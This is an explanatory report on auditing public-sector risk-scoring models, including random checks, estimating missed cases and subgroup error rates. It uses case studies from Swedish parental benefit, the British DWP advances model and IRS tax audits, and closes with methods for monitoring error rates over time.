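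Sensitivity here is calculated only from cancers that were diagnosed. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, compared with 262 and 93 without it. That is about 65 more known cancers in the AI group, although random assignment should have given both groups roughly the same number of cancers. Unless the difference is due to chance, some cancers in the standard group probably remained undiagnosed throughout the follow-up. If so, standard screening's true sensitivity was lower than 73.8%. Some of the extra cancers may also have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

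Follow-up can reveal errors far from the threshold. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports how an AI system scored earlier mammograms from women who later had interval cancers. Of 305 such cancers, 40.0% had the highest score of 10, but 7.5% had the lowest score of 1. Checking only cases just below a high threshold would have missed the cancers that scored 1.

Waiting is slow, and it reveals missed cases only if they come to light on their own. After two years, the hospital may be using a different version of the software. A faulty benefit claim may never come to light, so the office cannot rely on waiting.

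### Mixing targeted and random audits

Separate random checks take time that investigators could spend on suspicious cases. Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of tax audits could both recover unpaid tax and estimate how much tax people underreport. The IRS normally does separate audits for these purposes and randomly selects about 15,000 returns a year for the estimate.

The method uses a model to predict how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find. It divides returns into bands by predicted amount and draws more from the higher bands, but every return keeps some chance of selection. Weighting each selected return by the inverse of that chance gives an unbiased estimate for all returns. A setting controls how strongly the draw favours the higher bands, and a minimum chance for each band keeps the weights from becoming too large.

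The researchers replayed this on random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which they knew the result of every audit. Each year, a method could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000, and it learned the results a year later. The table compares several methods over 20 runs:

| How the method chooses returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Variation between runs | Audits finding under $200 |
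|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Some at random, model makes the estimate | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Some at random, estimate uses only those | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| New method, favouring revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| New method, favouring precision | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

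The new method found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random audits and had almost no bias, but its estimates varied a lot between runs. The typical error, counting both bias and variation, was about 25% for the more precise version of the new method and 15% for random audits. The error was lowest in this test, at about 10%, for the biased method that used some random audits and made its estimate with a model.

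Henderson and colleagues consider such estimates unacceptable for many public uses because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. They could measure the bias only because they had the result for every return, whereas a tax authority would not have results for the returns it did not audit. Accumulating more results also makes an unbiased estimate more reliable but may not remove a bias.

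The researchers wanted a national average in dollars, not the share of faulty returns missed in each group. If the benefits office used a mixed design, it would have to set a minimum number of claims for each group as well as for each band, because drawing claims by predicted risk can leave very few low-scoring ones from a small group.

### Objections to random checks

Random checks burden people whom nobody suspects. About 1,961 of the benefits office's 2,000 checks would involve sound claims, which is more than the 1,805 the system wrongly flagged. Henderson and colleagues note that taxpayers may see an audit that finds nothing as unfair, and that such an audit can make them less compliant in future.

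The random checks would also burden the groups unevenly. In group B, where the system already flags 10% of sound claims, they would investigate another 10%, doubling the burden on the group the office is trying to protect. In group A, they would add only about 1%. Sampling 500 claims from group B would halve the increase there and still let the office estimate the false negative rate at between 33% and 60%. The office can also pay claims before checking them, use records it already holds where these are good enough, and avoid selecting the same person twice. These steps reduce the burden but don't remove it, so the office should be prepared to act on the results.

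A related objection is that random checks cost money. In Shaw, *Machine Learning May Improve Audit Efficiency, Study Finds*, the IRS researcher Alan Plumley gives reasons both to increase and to reduce the number of random audits. The number had fallen by 43% over recent years, which made the estimates less reliable. But ordinary audits had fallen even faster, so random ones made up a growing share of the total and took resources away from recovering tax. Plumley suggests that doing more random audits might still cost less than changing how the IRS selects and records ordinary audits.

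Henderson agreed that cost matters but warned that an agency that puts its budget first might stop auditing some income groups even though people in them misreport. Henderson also said that random audits help keep a model from getting stuck in a feedback loop. The benefits office finds one faulty claim in about every 51 random checks, compared with two in every three investigations of flagged claims. Random checks are therefore a poor way to recover money, and the office should judge them by whether the estimates they produce could change its threshold, its model or its treatment of group B.

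A random sample will usually miss very rare faults. If 20 cleared claims in group A came from an organised fraud, a sample of 1,000 would have only a 21% chance of including one. To find such a scheme, the office would do better to follow up tips or look for claims that share a bank account. Random checks let the office estimate how many claims the system misses in total, including kinds that nobody thought to look for, but they can't be expected to find each one.

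Reviewers' own mistakes can substantially distort the estimated error rates. Suppose reviewers overlook 10% of faulty claims and wrongly find a fault in 1% of sound ones. In the sample from group A, they would identify 9 or 10 faulty claims and wrongly find a fault in about 10 sound ones. If we take the number of caught claims as given, the estimated false negative rate would be 32% when the true rate is 20%. In group B, the estimate would be 55% when the true rate is 50%, so the mistakes would also make the gap between the groups look smaller.

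If the office knows how often reviewers make each mistake, it can correct the estimate:

true faulty share = (share found faulty − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

To learn these rates, a second reviewer can independently re-examine every claim found faulty and a random sample of those found sound. This won't catch mistakes that both reviewers make for the same reason, such as relying on an incorrect file. Leipus simulated imperfect classifiers together with imperfect reviewers and found that sampling targeted at risky items made estimates less variable. This sampling could also bias the estimates considerably when the error rates or thresholds were badly matched to how common the problem was.

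### When letting refused cases through is unsafe

An organisation can sometimes check its refusals without reversing them. A moderator can look at a deleted post and decide whether it broke the rules, and a bank can ask a cardholder whether a blocked payment was genuine. In both cases the true answer already exists, so reviewing a random sample is enough and the organisation doesn't have to risk letting any of the refused cases through.

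When a lender refuses a loan or a court detains a defendant, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The only direct way to find out is to let some of these cases through. This is reasonable when the possible loss is small and the organisation both bears it and can stop the test if losses rise. Stripe comes close to meeting these conditions by randomly releasing a few suspicious payments within a monthly budget.

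Randomly overriding a system to test its predictions would be unsafe when a mistake could cause serious or irreversible harm, especially to people who have not agreed to take part. A court should not release defendants with a high risk of violence to find out whether its predictions are right, because those defendants could harm others. A hospital can withhold a random share of alerts that advise against a routine blood test, since the usual result of a mistake is an unnecessary test. It should not randomly withhold working sepsis alerts, because a patient could die. Lending falls between these cases because the bank can absorb a default, but the borrower may be left with debt and a damaged credit record.

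If random release is too dangerous, an organisation can have experts review refusals without seeing the original decision, or run a new system without using its output while staff still make the decisions. It can also limit random release to cases just above the threshold and lower the chance of release as the risk rises. The results then cover only cases that had some chance of release, so the error rate among the riskiest refusals remains unknown.

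## Random checks in welfare and tax systems, and what they found

Benefit offices and tax authorities can usually check whether a cleared case was correct without the risks that a court or lender would face. Agencies in Sweden, Britain and the United States have checked random samples of cases as well as those their systems selected. The samples varied in size, and what the agencies let outsiders see varied even more.

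### Parental benefit in Sweden

Sweden compensates parents who take time off work to care for a sick child. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used applicants' risk scores from a machine-learning model to decide which applications to investigate. For three years the agency refused to give journalists data on the model, arguing that this would help fraudsters. But its supervisory body, the ISF, had data from 2017 that it had used for a critical report in 2018, and it released this data under Sweden's freedom-of-information law. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* explains how the journalists analysed the data.

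The data cover 6,129 investigations and show whether each one found a mistake in the application, deliberate or not. The model chose 5,082 of these cases, and the agency drew the other 1,047 at random. There were 977,730 applications that year, so the model picked out about one in 190. A random sample of 1,047 would contain five or six of those, and the rest would be cases the model had cleared.

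The journalists used the random sample to estimate what the model had missed in each group:

1. They multiplied the group's share of the random sample by 977,730 to estimate how many applications it had made. Men made up 43.94% of the sample, which gives about 429,600.
2. They multiplied this by the share of the group's random cases that contained a mistake, to estimate its faulty applications.
3. They subtracted the faulty applications that the model had caught.

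The remainder is the number of faulty applications the model cleared. From these figures they calculated error rates for each group and compared them. A person has a "foreign background" here if they or both their parents were born abroad.

| Groups compared | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of false positive rates | Ratio of precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women to men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
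| Foreign to Swedish background | About 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree to degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below to above median income | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

In the random sample, women were no more likely than men to have made a mistake, yet the model selected them over one and a half times as often, and its flags on them were slightly less reliable. Because the sample contained only about 590 women and 460 men, it could have missed a true difference of up to about five percentage points if roughly a fifth of applications were faulty. Even then, women would be at most about a quarter more likely than men to make a mistake. These figures don't prove that a stricter standard was applied to women, because a system that selects only the highest scores can select one group more often even when average risks are equal. The agency did not show that this was the reason, as it would have had to.

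The results for people of foreign background are harder to judge. The model's flags were correct more often for them than for people of Swedish background, so by the hit-rate test it flagged, if anything, too few of them. But among people who had made no mistake, those of foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be investigated as those of Swedish background. The flagged cases alone could not have shown this difference.

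Multiplying the first and last ratios (2.5 × 1.2) shows that the model found mistakes in applications from people of foreign background about three times as often as in those from people of Swedish background. Unless people of foreign background also made mistakes at least three times as often, the model was catching a larger share of their mistakes. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to miss mistakes by people of Swedish background, as well as by men, graduates and people with above-median incomes.

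However, it missed nearly all faulty applications in every group. In a random sample that the agency used to estimate fraud, 20.2% of applications had at least one wrongly paid day. If that share held in 2017, about 197,500 applications were faulty, and 5,082 investigations could have caught at most 2.6% of them. When an agency can investigate so few cases, false negative rates are a poor way to compare groups. Rates of 98% and 99% look similar, but the system catches 2% of faulty applications in the first group and half that share in the second.

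The fraud estimate also relied on a cutoff, because the agency's caseworkers recorded which days the agency had paid wrongly but not whether the parent had meant to cheat. The agency counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, so it classified nearly a quarter of the faulty applications as fraudulent. With a cutoff of four days, the share would have been just over 6%. A random sample can measure how common mistakes are, but measuring fraud also requires examining intent.

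### The agency's own fairness test

The ISF concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected this and questioned whether the ISF's method was an accepted one. It later designed its own test, which has up to three steps for each group:

1. Compare the group's share of the random sample with its share of the cases the model selected. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points.
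2. If it fails, compare its share of the selected cases with its share of the correct flags. It fails again if these differ by more than 10 points.
3. If it fails both steps, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

When the journalists ran the 2017 data through the first two steps, only people with higher education failed the first step, because their share had halved, and every group passed the second. The agency could therefore have kept using the model unchanged.

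The first step tolerates large differences. Women made up 56% of the random sample and men 44%. The model would fail only if men's share of the selected cases fell to 22%, when it would be selecting more than three and a half times as many women as men. A group that passes this step skips the next one, so nobody checks whether the model's flags are less reliable for that group.

The second step also works poorly for small groups. Suppose a group makes up 8% of the selected cases and every flag on it is wrong. Its share of the correct flags is then zero, only eight percentage points below its share of the selected cases, so it passes. Comparing the groups' precision directly would reveal the problem. The agency's test also looks at one characteristic at a time, so it could miss a problem that mainly affects women of foreign background. The journalists could not check for such a problem either,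 because they could not combine characteristics in the ISF's data.

### When a human makes the final decision

The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. According to Lighthouse Reports (2024), Anders Viseth, the official in charge of the fraud model, argued that an investigation is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. The journalists replied that the agency delays payments during investigations, and that some parents had been left without money for basic needs. When they asked why the agency had designed an equal-treatment test if being investigated did people no harm, it answered only that it had considered a test appropriate.

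Many organisations defend their systems by pointing out that investigators review the flagged cases. If the investigators judge every case correctly, a false positive never leads to a wrongful refusal. But the investigation itself, including the wait, is a burden, and the false positive rate measures how often it falls on people with sound claims. This review also can't catch errors in the cases that the system clears.

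An agency can measure part of the burden, as DWP does with its median delay of one day for requests that an employee approves after a flag. This is better evidence than a general assurance, and a day is a short delay for most claimants. But the median shows only that half of these people waited a day or less, not how long the others waited. It also leaves out people whose valid requests an employee refused.

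David Nolan of Amnesty International also asked how applicants in Sweden could challenge a decision when they were unlikely to know that an algorithm had flagged them.

The Swedish data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the welfare agency took the model out of use during the inspection, and that the authority then closed the case because the risks had ceased, without ruling on whether the model discriminated. The agency said it had withdrawn the model to assess its compliance with the EU's new AI law. It had no plans to bring the model back, partly because it now receives data on absences directly from employers. This data could reduce the need to guess who is making mistakes.

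### The British advances model

DWP's model for screening requests for Universal Credit advances is still in use. The department's 2025 fairness assessment, which covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025, gives two ratios for each group. The referral ratio compares how often the model flagged the group's requests with how often it flagged those of a comparison group. The correct-referral ratio compares the two groups' precision, meaning the share of flags that an employee confirmed by refusing payment.

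| Group | Comparison group | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
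| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49.24 is for people aged 66 and over, who made up only 0.1% of the data and can claim this benefit only in unusual circumstances, such as through a younger partner. The results for people aged 55 to 65 are more worrying. The model flagged them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and its flags on them were right little more than half as often. Because a larger share of their flags was wrong, their requests were more than 2.8 times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

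DWP considers a result good when both ratios point in the same direction. By this standard, the model did well for the youngest groups and badly for those over 44, and DWP conceded that the model was not working as well as expected. DWP also counted the result for non-UK nationals as a mismatch, because the model flagged them more than twice as often without being right more often. It promised to retrain the model and repeat the analysis, but concluded that there were minimal concerns about discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model in the meantime.

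DWP's method considered only the direction of differences between groups, which can hide a large problem. The model flagged couples slightly less often than single people, and its flags on couples were also right less often, so DWP called this a good outcome. But the flags on couples were right only about a quarter as often. For example, if 40% of flagged single claimants were committing fraud, fewer than 10% of flagged couples would be. This may have an innocent explanation, such as a different mix of risks among couples, but the method gave DWP no reason to look for one.

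The assessment leaves out most of the characteristics that British equality law protects. Claimants can answer optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity, but DWP uses the answers only if at least 70% of the people concerned have given one. Too few of the people the model flagged had answered. Age was the only protected characteristic left, because every claimant gives a date of birth. DWP's reason for the rule is sound, since people who answer may differ from those who don't, but the rule means nobody outside the department knows whether the model makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than another. Amnesty International told Parliament that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

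### How a half-and-half sample could show a gain of 2.9

DWP's control group includes a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. The department uses this sample to guard against confirmation bias and monitor false negatives. According to the annex to the assessment, DWP combines these requests "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk ones. The department then compares the share of fraud among all high-risk requests with the share in the combined sample, and finds the model 2.9 times as effective.

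If "equal proportions" means that half the sample is high-risk and half is low-risk, this result is impossible apart from chance. Let *H* be the share of high-risk requests that are fraudulent, and *L* the share of low-risk ones. The combined sample then has a fraud rate of (*H* + *L*) ÷ 2, and the gain is

*H* ÷ [(*H* + *L*) ÷ 2] = 2*H* ÷ (*H* + *L*)

This is highest when *L* is zero, meaning that the model misses no fraud, and even then the gain is only 2.

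The figure has at least two possible explanations. DWP may have weighted the two halves to match their shares of all requests. Or it may have sampled the same percentage of high-risk and low-risk requests, which would make high-risk requests as uncommon in the sample as they are overall. The published description does not make clear which it did, but either way the sample would represent all the requests that the model scored.

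In that case, the gain is enough to work out the false negative rate, provided that one other number is known. Suppose the model flags 5% of requests, and fraud is 2.9 times as common among these as among requests in general. The flagged requests then contain 5% × 2.9, or 14.5%, of all the fraud, and the model misses the other 85.5%. The same calculation for other shares gives:

| Share of requests flagged | Share of fraud caught | False negative rate |
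|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 2.9% | 97.1% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 29.0% | 71.0% |
| 20% | 58.0% | 42.0% |

A model that is "three times more effective" could therefore miss less than half of the fraud or nearly all of it. For comparison, the invented benefits office has a gain of 13.6 and flags 5.7% of its claims, so it catches 77% of the faulty ones. DWP does not disclose the scale of the model's use, citing the risk to fraud prevention, so readers cannot tell which row applies. The department can tell, but it has not published a false negative rate for the model overall or for any group.

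### A random sample, but no random enquiry programme

This sample is hard to reconcile with what DWP's most senior official told Parliament in December 2025. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to the committee that examines public spending, Schofield (2025) writes that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme to measure how many requests for advances are fraudulent. The department instead infers the level from its wider fraud statistics, which put the loss for 2024–25 between zero and £60 million.

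A random sample that represents all requests would give a direct estimate of the fraud rate, with a margin of error. DWP does not use its sample this way, possibly because the sample is very small, because it excludes requests that other fraud controls pick up, or because employees check requests less thoroughly than a formal enquiry would. Each of these problems would also weaken the claim that the model is 2.9 times as effective as a random check, and DWP gives no margin of error for that figure.

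Schofield also disclosed that, over three years, employees refused about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. In 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported around 100,000 fraudulent claims for advances in 18 months, worth roughly £100 million to £150 million. Fraud has fallen greatly since then, but according to the letter, most of the improvement came from DWP's controls as a whole. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that such small savings raise doubts about whether the tool is proportionate. The savings figure excludes any fraudsters whom the model deterred from applying, and no sample of requests could reveal them.

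Later disclosures have added little about error rates. DWP planned to publish an effectiveness assessment in 2026, and Trendall expected it to describe the retraining. On 3 September, the committee published DWP's letter about that assessment, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

In August, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain closed an inquiry into whether the model disadvantaged people of certain nationalities. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP showed the watchdog classified information, which satisfied it that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. But even without using nationality, the model can flag non-UK nationals more often if other details of their claims resemble those of past frauds. DWP's own assessment found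 that it flagged them 2.27 times as often as UK nationals.

In October, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals had proved correct, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) gives none of these figures. The Department for Work and Pensions said it does not use AI models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The advances model sends requests to an employee for review, which the department evidently does not count as a fraud investigation.

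Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to choose existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a claim is correct. DWP again stressed that staff would make all the decisions. If staff also began reviewing a random sample of the claims the model did not select during the trial, DWP could measure what the model misses before relying on it.

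### Race and American tax audits

The US tax authority, the IRS, has a much larger programme of random checks, and researchers have used it to explain a racial gap in its ordinary audits. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and calculated a range for the true gap. They found that the IRS audited between 1.2% and 1.7% of Black taxpayers' returns and about 0.4% of other taxpayers' returns, a rate 2.9 to 4.7 times as high for Black taxpayers.

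Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the income of low-paid workers, and the IRS audits people who claim this credit more than most other taxpayers. This could explain only part of the gap, because even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others.

The researchers used nearly 72,000 of the IRS's random research audits to learn what audits would have found on returns that the agency had not selected. Larger amounts of unpaid tax did not explain the gap in audit rates. The researchers divided claimants into ten bands by how much tax they had underreported, and found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants in every band.

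The random audits also let the researchers test other ways of choosing whom to audit, since they knew the result for every return in the sample. Much of the gap depended on what the selection rule was designed to find. In a hypothetical example, one claimant hides business income and underpays by $5,000 in total, of which $1,000 is a credit they were not entitled to. Another wrongly claims a child and receives $3,000 too much in credits. A rule that ranks claimants by wrongly claimed credits would put the second person first, while ranking them by total unpaid tax would reverse the order.

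The IRS has said that its main programme for auditing these claimants aims to find wrongly claimed credits. In the simulations, this goal led to more audits of Black claimants than of others, while aiming to find the most unpaid tax of any kind led to fewer. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black, while returns from Black claimants more often appeared to break the rules on claiming children.

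The hospital care algorithm had a similar problem because its target was cost. The tax case involves more of a policy choice, because wrongly claimed credits are a real loss and the IRS may have reasons to concentrate on them, including the cost of audits. Targeting total unpaid tax instead would recover more money, but each audit would cost more, since checking a business's income takes more work than checking whether a child qualifies.

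The choice of goal did not fully explain the gap in audit rates. Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black claimants even more often than their higher rate of wrongly claimed credits would imply. They suggest that some of the information used for prediction, such as child custody records, may work less well for Black taxpayers. This part of the evidence is weaker because the IRS keeps its selection model confidential, so the researchers had to experiment with their own models.

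The human decision in these audits may also do little to protect people. The IRS conducts about 70% of them by post and generally disallows the item in question if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time. When the audit comes before a refund, the IRS typically freezes the money until the audit is settled. Someone who doesn't understand the letter or can't find the right documents can therefore lose a credit they were entitled to without anybody weighing the evidence. The IRS would record this as a successful audit, which is another reason not to judge the selection rule by ordinary audits alone.

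Random audits made up only about 2% of all audited returns for 2014, and the researchers needed several years of them to compare groups within a single type of claimant. The IRS researcher Alan Plumley described a 43% fall in the number of random audits, which would make a study like this harder to repeat.

### Random checks of refused claims

An agency can also draw a random sample of the people it turned down. The American food assistance and unemployment insurance programmes have long required states to check samples of these refusals as well as of the benefits they pay. In food assistance, reviewers check whether the state was right to refuse or end benefits and whether it followed the proper procedure. In unemployment insurance, they sample refusals separately by reason, such as too little past earnings or how the person left their job.

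This check of refused claims can find people whom the state wrongly refused and who never appealed. It is not counter-sampling, because a refused claim is a flagged case. DWP's assessment has no equivalent. A second review of a random sample of refusals would show how far the assessment's correct-referral ratios can be trusted.

### What each sample allowed

The three samples of claims and tax returns answered different questions:

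| | Sweden | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cases | 1,047 | Not published | Nearly 72,000 |
| Groups that could be compared | Sex, background, education and income, one at a time | Age, nationality and a few details of the claim | Race, estimated from names and neighbourhoods |
| Main result | Error rates by group, including missed cases | One overall gain for the model | An explanation for much of the gap |
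| Main obstacle | The model and its inputs are secret | No false negative rates, and the share flagged is secret | The real selection model is secret |

Sample size explains some of the differences. The Swedish sample was large enough to compare men with women, but it might have been too small to compare, say, women of foreign background in different income bands. The American researchers had almost seventy times as many cases and the full tax return for each one, which let them test other selection rules. Nobody could do this with the Swedish data, which contained outcomes and a single characteristic but none of the information the model had used.

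Access to the data mattered at least as much. The Swedish agency already had the results of its random checks but kept defending the model. Outsiders could estimate the model's errors only because another public body had a copy of the data and agreed to release it. DWP already has a random sample of low-risk requests and every claimant's date of birth. If the sample is large enough, DWP could publish false negative rates by age without doing extra checks.

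## Monitoring subgroup error rates over time

Suppose the hypothetical benefits office updates its model and the false positive rate in group B doubles from 10% to 20%. Over a year, the system would wrongly flag 1,900 people in the group instead of 950. Overall accuracy would fall only from 97.0% to 96.1%, which a manager could attribute to chance. To notice such a change, the office has to track each group's error rates separately, without reacting to every random fluctuation.

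### What a periodic report should contain

A periodic report needs enough detail for readers to recalculate its figures. This example covers two quarters, and the model update took effect on 1 April. The office checks a sample of 1,000 cleared claims per group each year, 250 in each quarter. The brackets give 95% ranges.

| | A, Jan–Mar | B, Jan–Mar | A, Apr–Jun | B, Apr–Jun |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
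| Model version | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Threshold | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Claims | 22,500 | 2,500 | 22,500 | 2,500 |
| Flagged and found faulty | 900 | 62 | 903 | 63 |
| Flagged and found sound | 214 | 238 | 217 | 475 |
| Cleared | 21,386 | 2,200 | 21,380 | 1,962 |
| Cleared claims checked at random | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Faulty claims among those checked | 3 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Estimated missed claims | 257 | 62 | 171 | 63 |
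| False positive rate | 1.0% (0.9–1.1) | 10% (9–11) | 1.0% (0.9–1.1) | 20% (18–22) |
| False negative rate | 22% (6–45) | 50% (29–67) | 16% (2–40) | 50% (30–66) |
| Precision | 81% (78–83) | 21% (16–25) | 81% (78–83) | 12% (9–14) |
| False positive rate relative to group A | 1 | 10 | 1 | 20 |

The ranges for group B's false positive rate don't overlap, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. The system caught about as many faulty claims in the group as before, so nearly all the extra flags were wrong. Given the version number, the update is the first possible cause to investigate.

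The false negative rates should be read with more caution. Group A's rate appears to fall from 22% to 16%, but only because reviewers found two faulty claims in the sample instead of three. Each of these represents about 86 cleared claims, so finding one fewer also raises the estimate of overall accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, which would partly hide the damage in group B. The office should report false negative rates over the latest four quarters combined and use the quarterly figures only as an early sign.

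The comparison group should stay the same from one report to the next. If the office compared every group with whichever had the lowest rate that quarter, a lucky result in one small group would make all the others look worse. Readers also need the counts behind each ratio. DWP's fairness assessment gives ratios, but a ratio of 2 could come from 2 mistakes compared with 1, or from 2,000 compared with 1,000.

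### Small groups

Suppose the office also wants to follow women over 60 in group B, who make about 40 sound claims a quarter. If their underlying false positive rate is 10%, the system will wrongly flag an average of four of these claims a quarter. By chance alone, the number will usually vary between one and eight, so the reported rate will vary between 2.5% and 20%. If the office tracks 20 groups of this size, there's a 57% chance that at least one will show a rate of 20% or more in any quarter, even if every group's underlying rate is still 10%.

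A report can state the smallest gap its data could reveal. For this group, the true rate would have to reach about 23% before a comparison with the rest of group B would be likely to find the difference in one quarter. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an auditing procedure on invented patient records for 16 medical prediction tasks, divided into groups in 15 ways. How often a gap was statistically significant correlated more closely with its size relative to the smallest gap the data could reveal (a rank correlation of 0.78) than with its size alone (0.56). A report may therefore show no significant gap just because it has too few cases.

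Even a large group can have too few faulty claims for a reliable false negative rate. Group B makes 2,500 claims a quarter, but only about 125 are faulty.

One way to steady the figures is to let small groups borrow information from larger ones. A basic version of this method combines a group's own rate with the average for similar groups:

estimate = *w* × the group's own rate + (1 − *w*) × the average rate

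The weight *w* is larger when the group has more cases and when true error rates differ more between groups. Suppose the system wrongly flags eight of the 40 women, a raw rate of 20%, and the true rates of such groups typically vary by about three percentage points around an average of 10%. Then *w* is about 0.29 and the estimate is 12.9%. With 80 wrong flags among 400 sound claims, the raw rate would be the same, but *w* would be 0.8 and the estimate 18%.

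*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for combinations of characteristics. The estimate for women over 60, for example, can draw on the figures for all women, everyone over 60 and the whole population. A statistical formula determines each source's weight from the same data, so the analyst doesn't have to set aside any cases for this.

The researchers tested SureMap by drawing small samples from large data sets and comparing its estimates with the rates in the full data. SureMap was more accurate than the competing methods on hospital records and on a language model's predictions of income, with the largest gains for small groups. On speech recognition errors, it did about as well as an older method of the same type. In another test, they estimated the errors of one income model in 50 American states and territories. Using results from the other places typically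 halved the estimation error compared with raw group averages, and improved the estimates in all but two places.

Khodak and colleagues warn that the method makes groups look more alike than they are. If the true rate for the 40 women had risen to 20%, an estimate of 12.9% would hide most of the rise. Borrowing data from the other groups could also delay an alarm, because it would pull the estimate back towards the old level. The office should therefore print the raw count and a range beside any adjusted estimate.

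It is sometimes better not to report an error rate for a very small group. In the COMPAS test data used in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026), there were seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One model's largest gap in error rates between any two groups was 1.000, the highest possible value, but it was 0.296 without the groups of fewer than 30 people.

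A minimum of 30 cases is a convention and doesn't guarantee a reliable figure. If a system wrongly flags three people out of 30, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 27%. A sensible rule is to withhold a rate when its range is too wide to support any decision, or when the group is so small that readers could recognise someone. The office should still state that it has withheld the figure and why, and publish it once several quarters combined provide enough cases. When it withholds a figure for privacy, it must also check that readers can't work it out by subtracting the other groups' numbers from the total.

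### When nobody has recorded the group

Many organisations don't record characteristics such as ethnicity. They have three main ways to fill the gap, and each adds its own errors.

The first method is to ask people which group they belong to. Their answers are usually the best evidence of how they describe themselves, but people who were wrongly flagged may be less willing to answer. If half of the wrongly flagged people in group B answer a survey, compared with 80% of those in the group who had sound claims and were not flagged, an actual false positive rate of 10% would appear to be 6.5%. Asking everyone when they apply avoids this problem, provided that caseworkers cannot see the answers, though some people may still distrust the question.

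The second is linkage, matching the office's files to another source that records the characteristic, such as a health register. Some matches will be wrong, and others will fail because a person has moved or changed their name. If the model tends to flag people who have recently moved, the linked data will leave out many of the people the model wrongly flagged.

The third is to infer the group from a name and address. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B, which makes up 20% of a claimant's neighbourhood and 10% of all claimants. If name and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, the two clues combine like this:

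- Group B: 0.6 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 1.2
- Group A: 0.4 × 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 0.36

The probability that the claimant belongs to group B is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.36), or 77%.

Treating such guesses as facts usually makes the gap between groups look smaller than it is. If 30% of the people whom the office labels as group B actually belong to group A, and the lists are otherwise the right size, the false positive rates will appear to be 7.3% for group B and 1.3% for group A instead of 10% and 1%, so the ratio falls from 10 to less than 6. But the gap may look larger than it is if the model flags people because of where they live and the office guesses their group from the same information. Because the bias can go either way, Elzayn and colleagues gave a range for the racial gap in American tax audits.

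Whichever method it uses, the office should report error rates separately for people whose group is unknown. If their error rates are very different from everyone else's, the missing group information could change the result.

### How repeated testing produces false alarms

An office that checks its figures more often will find problems sooner but also raise more false alarms. If it runs a separate test on each week's data at the 5% level, and nothing is wrong, it should expect two or three false alarms a year and has a 93% chance of at least one. Testing all the data collected so far each week instead lowers that chance to about one in three, still far above 5%.

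The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% among the planned tests. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) uses this approach to monitor whether a deployed decision is still good enough. With 52 weekly reviews, each test may have about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of any false alarm during the year stays at or below 5% if each review has plenty of data. The office must choose the number of reviews in advance, because the 5% limit is no longer guaranteed if it adds a review, for example after a worrying newspaper article.

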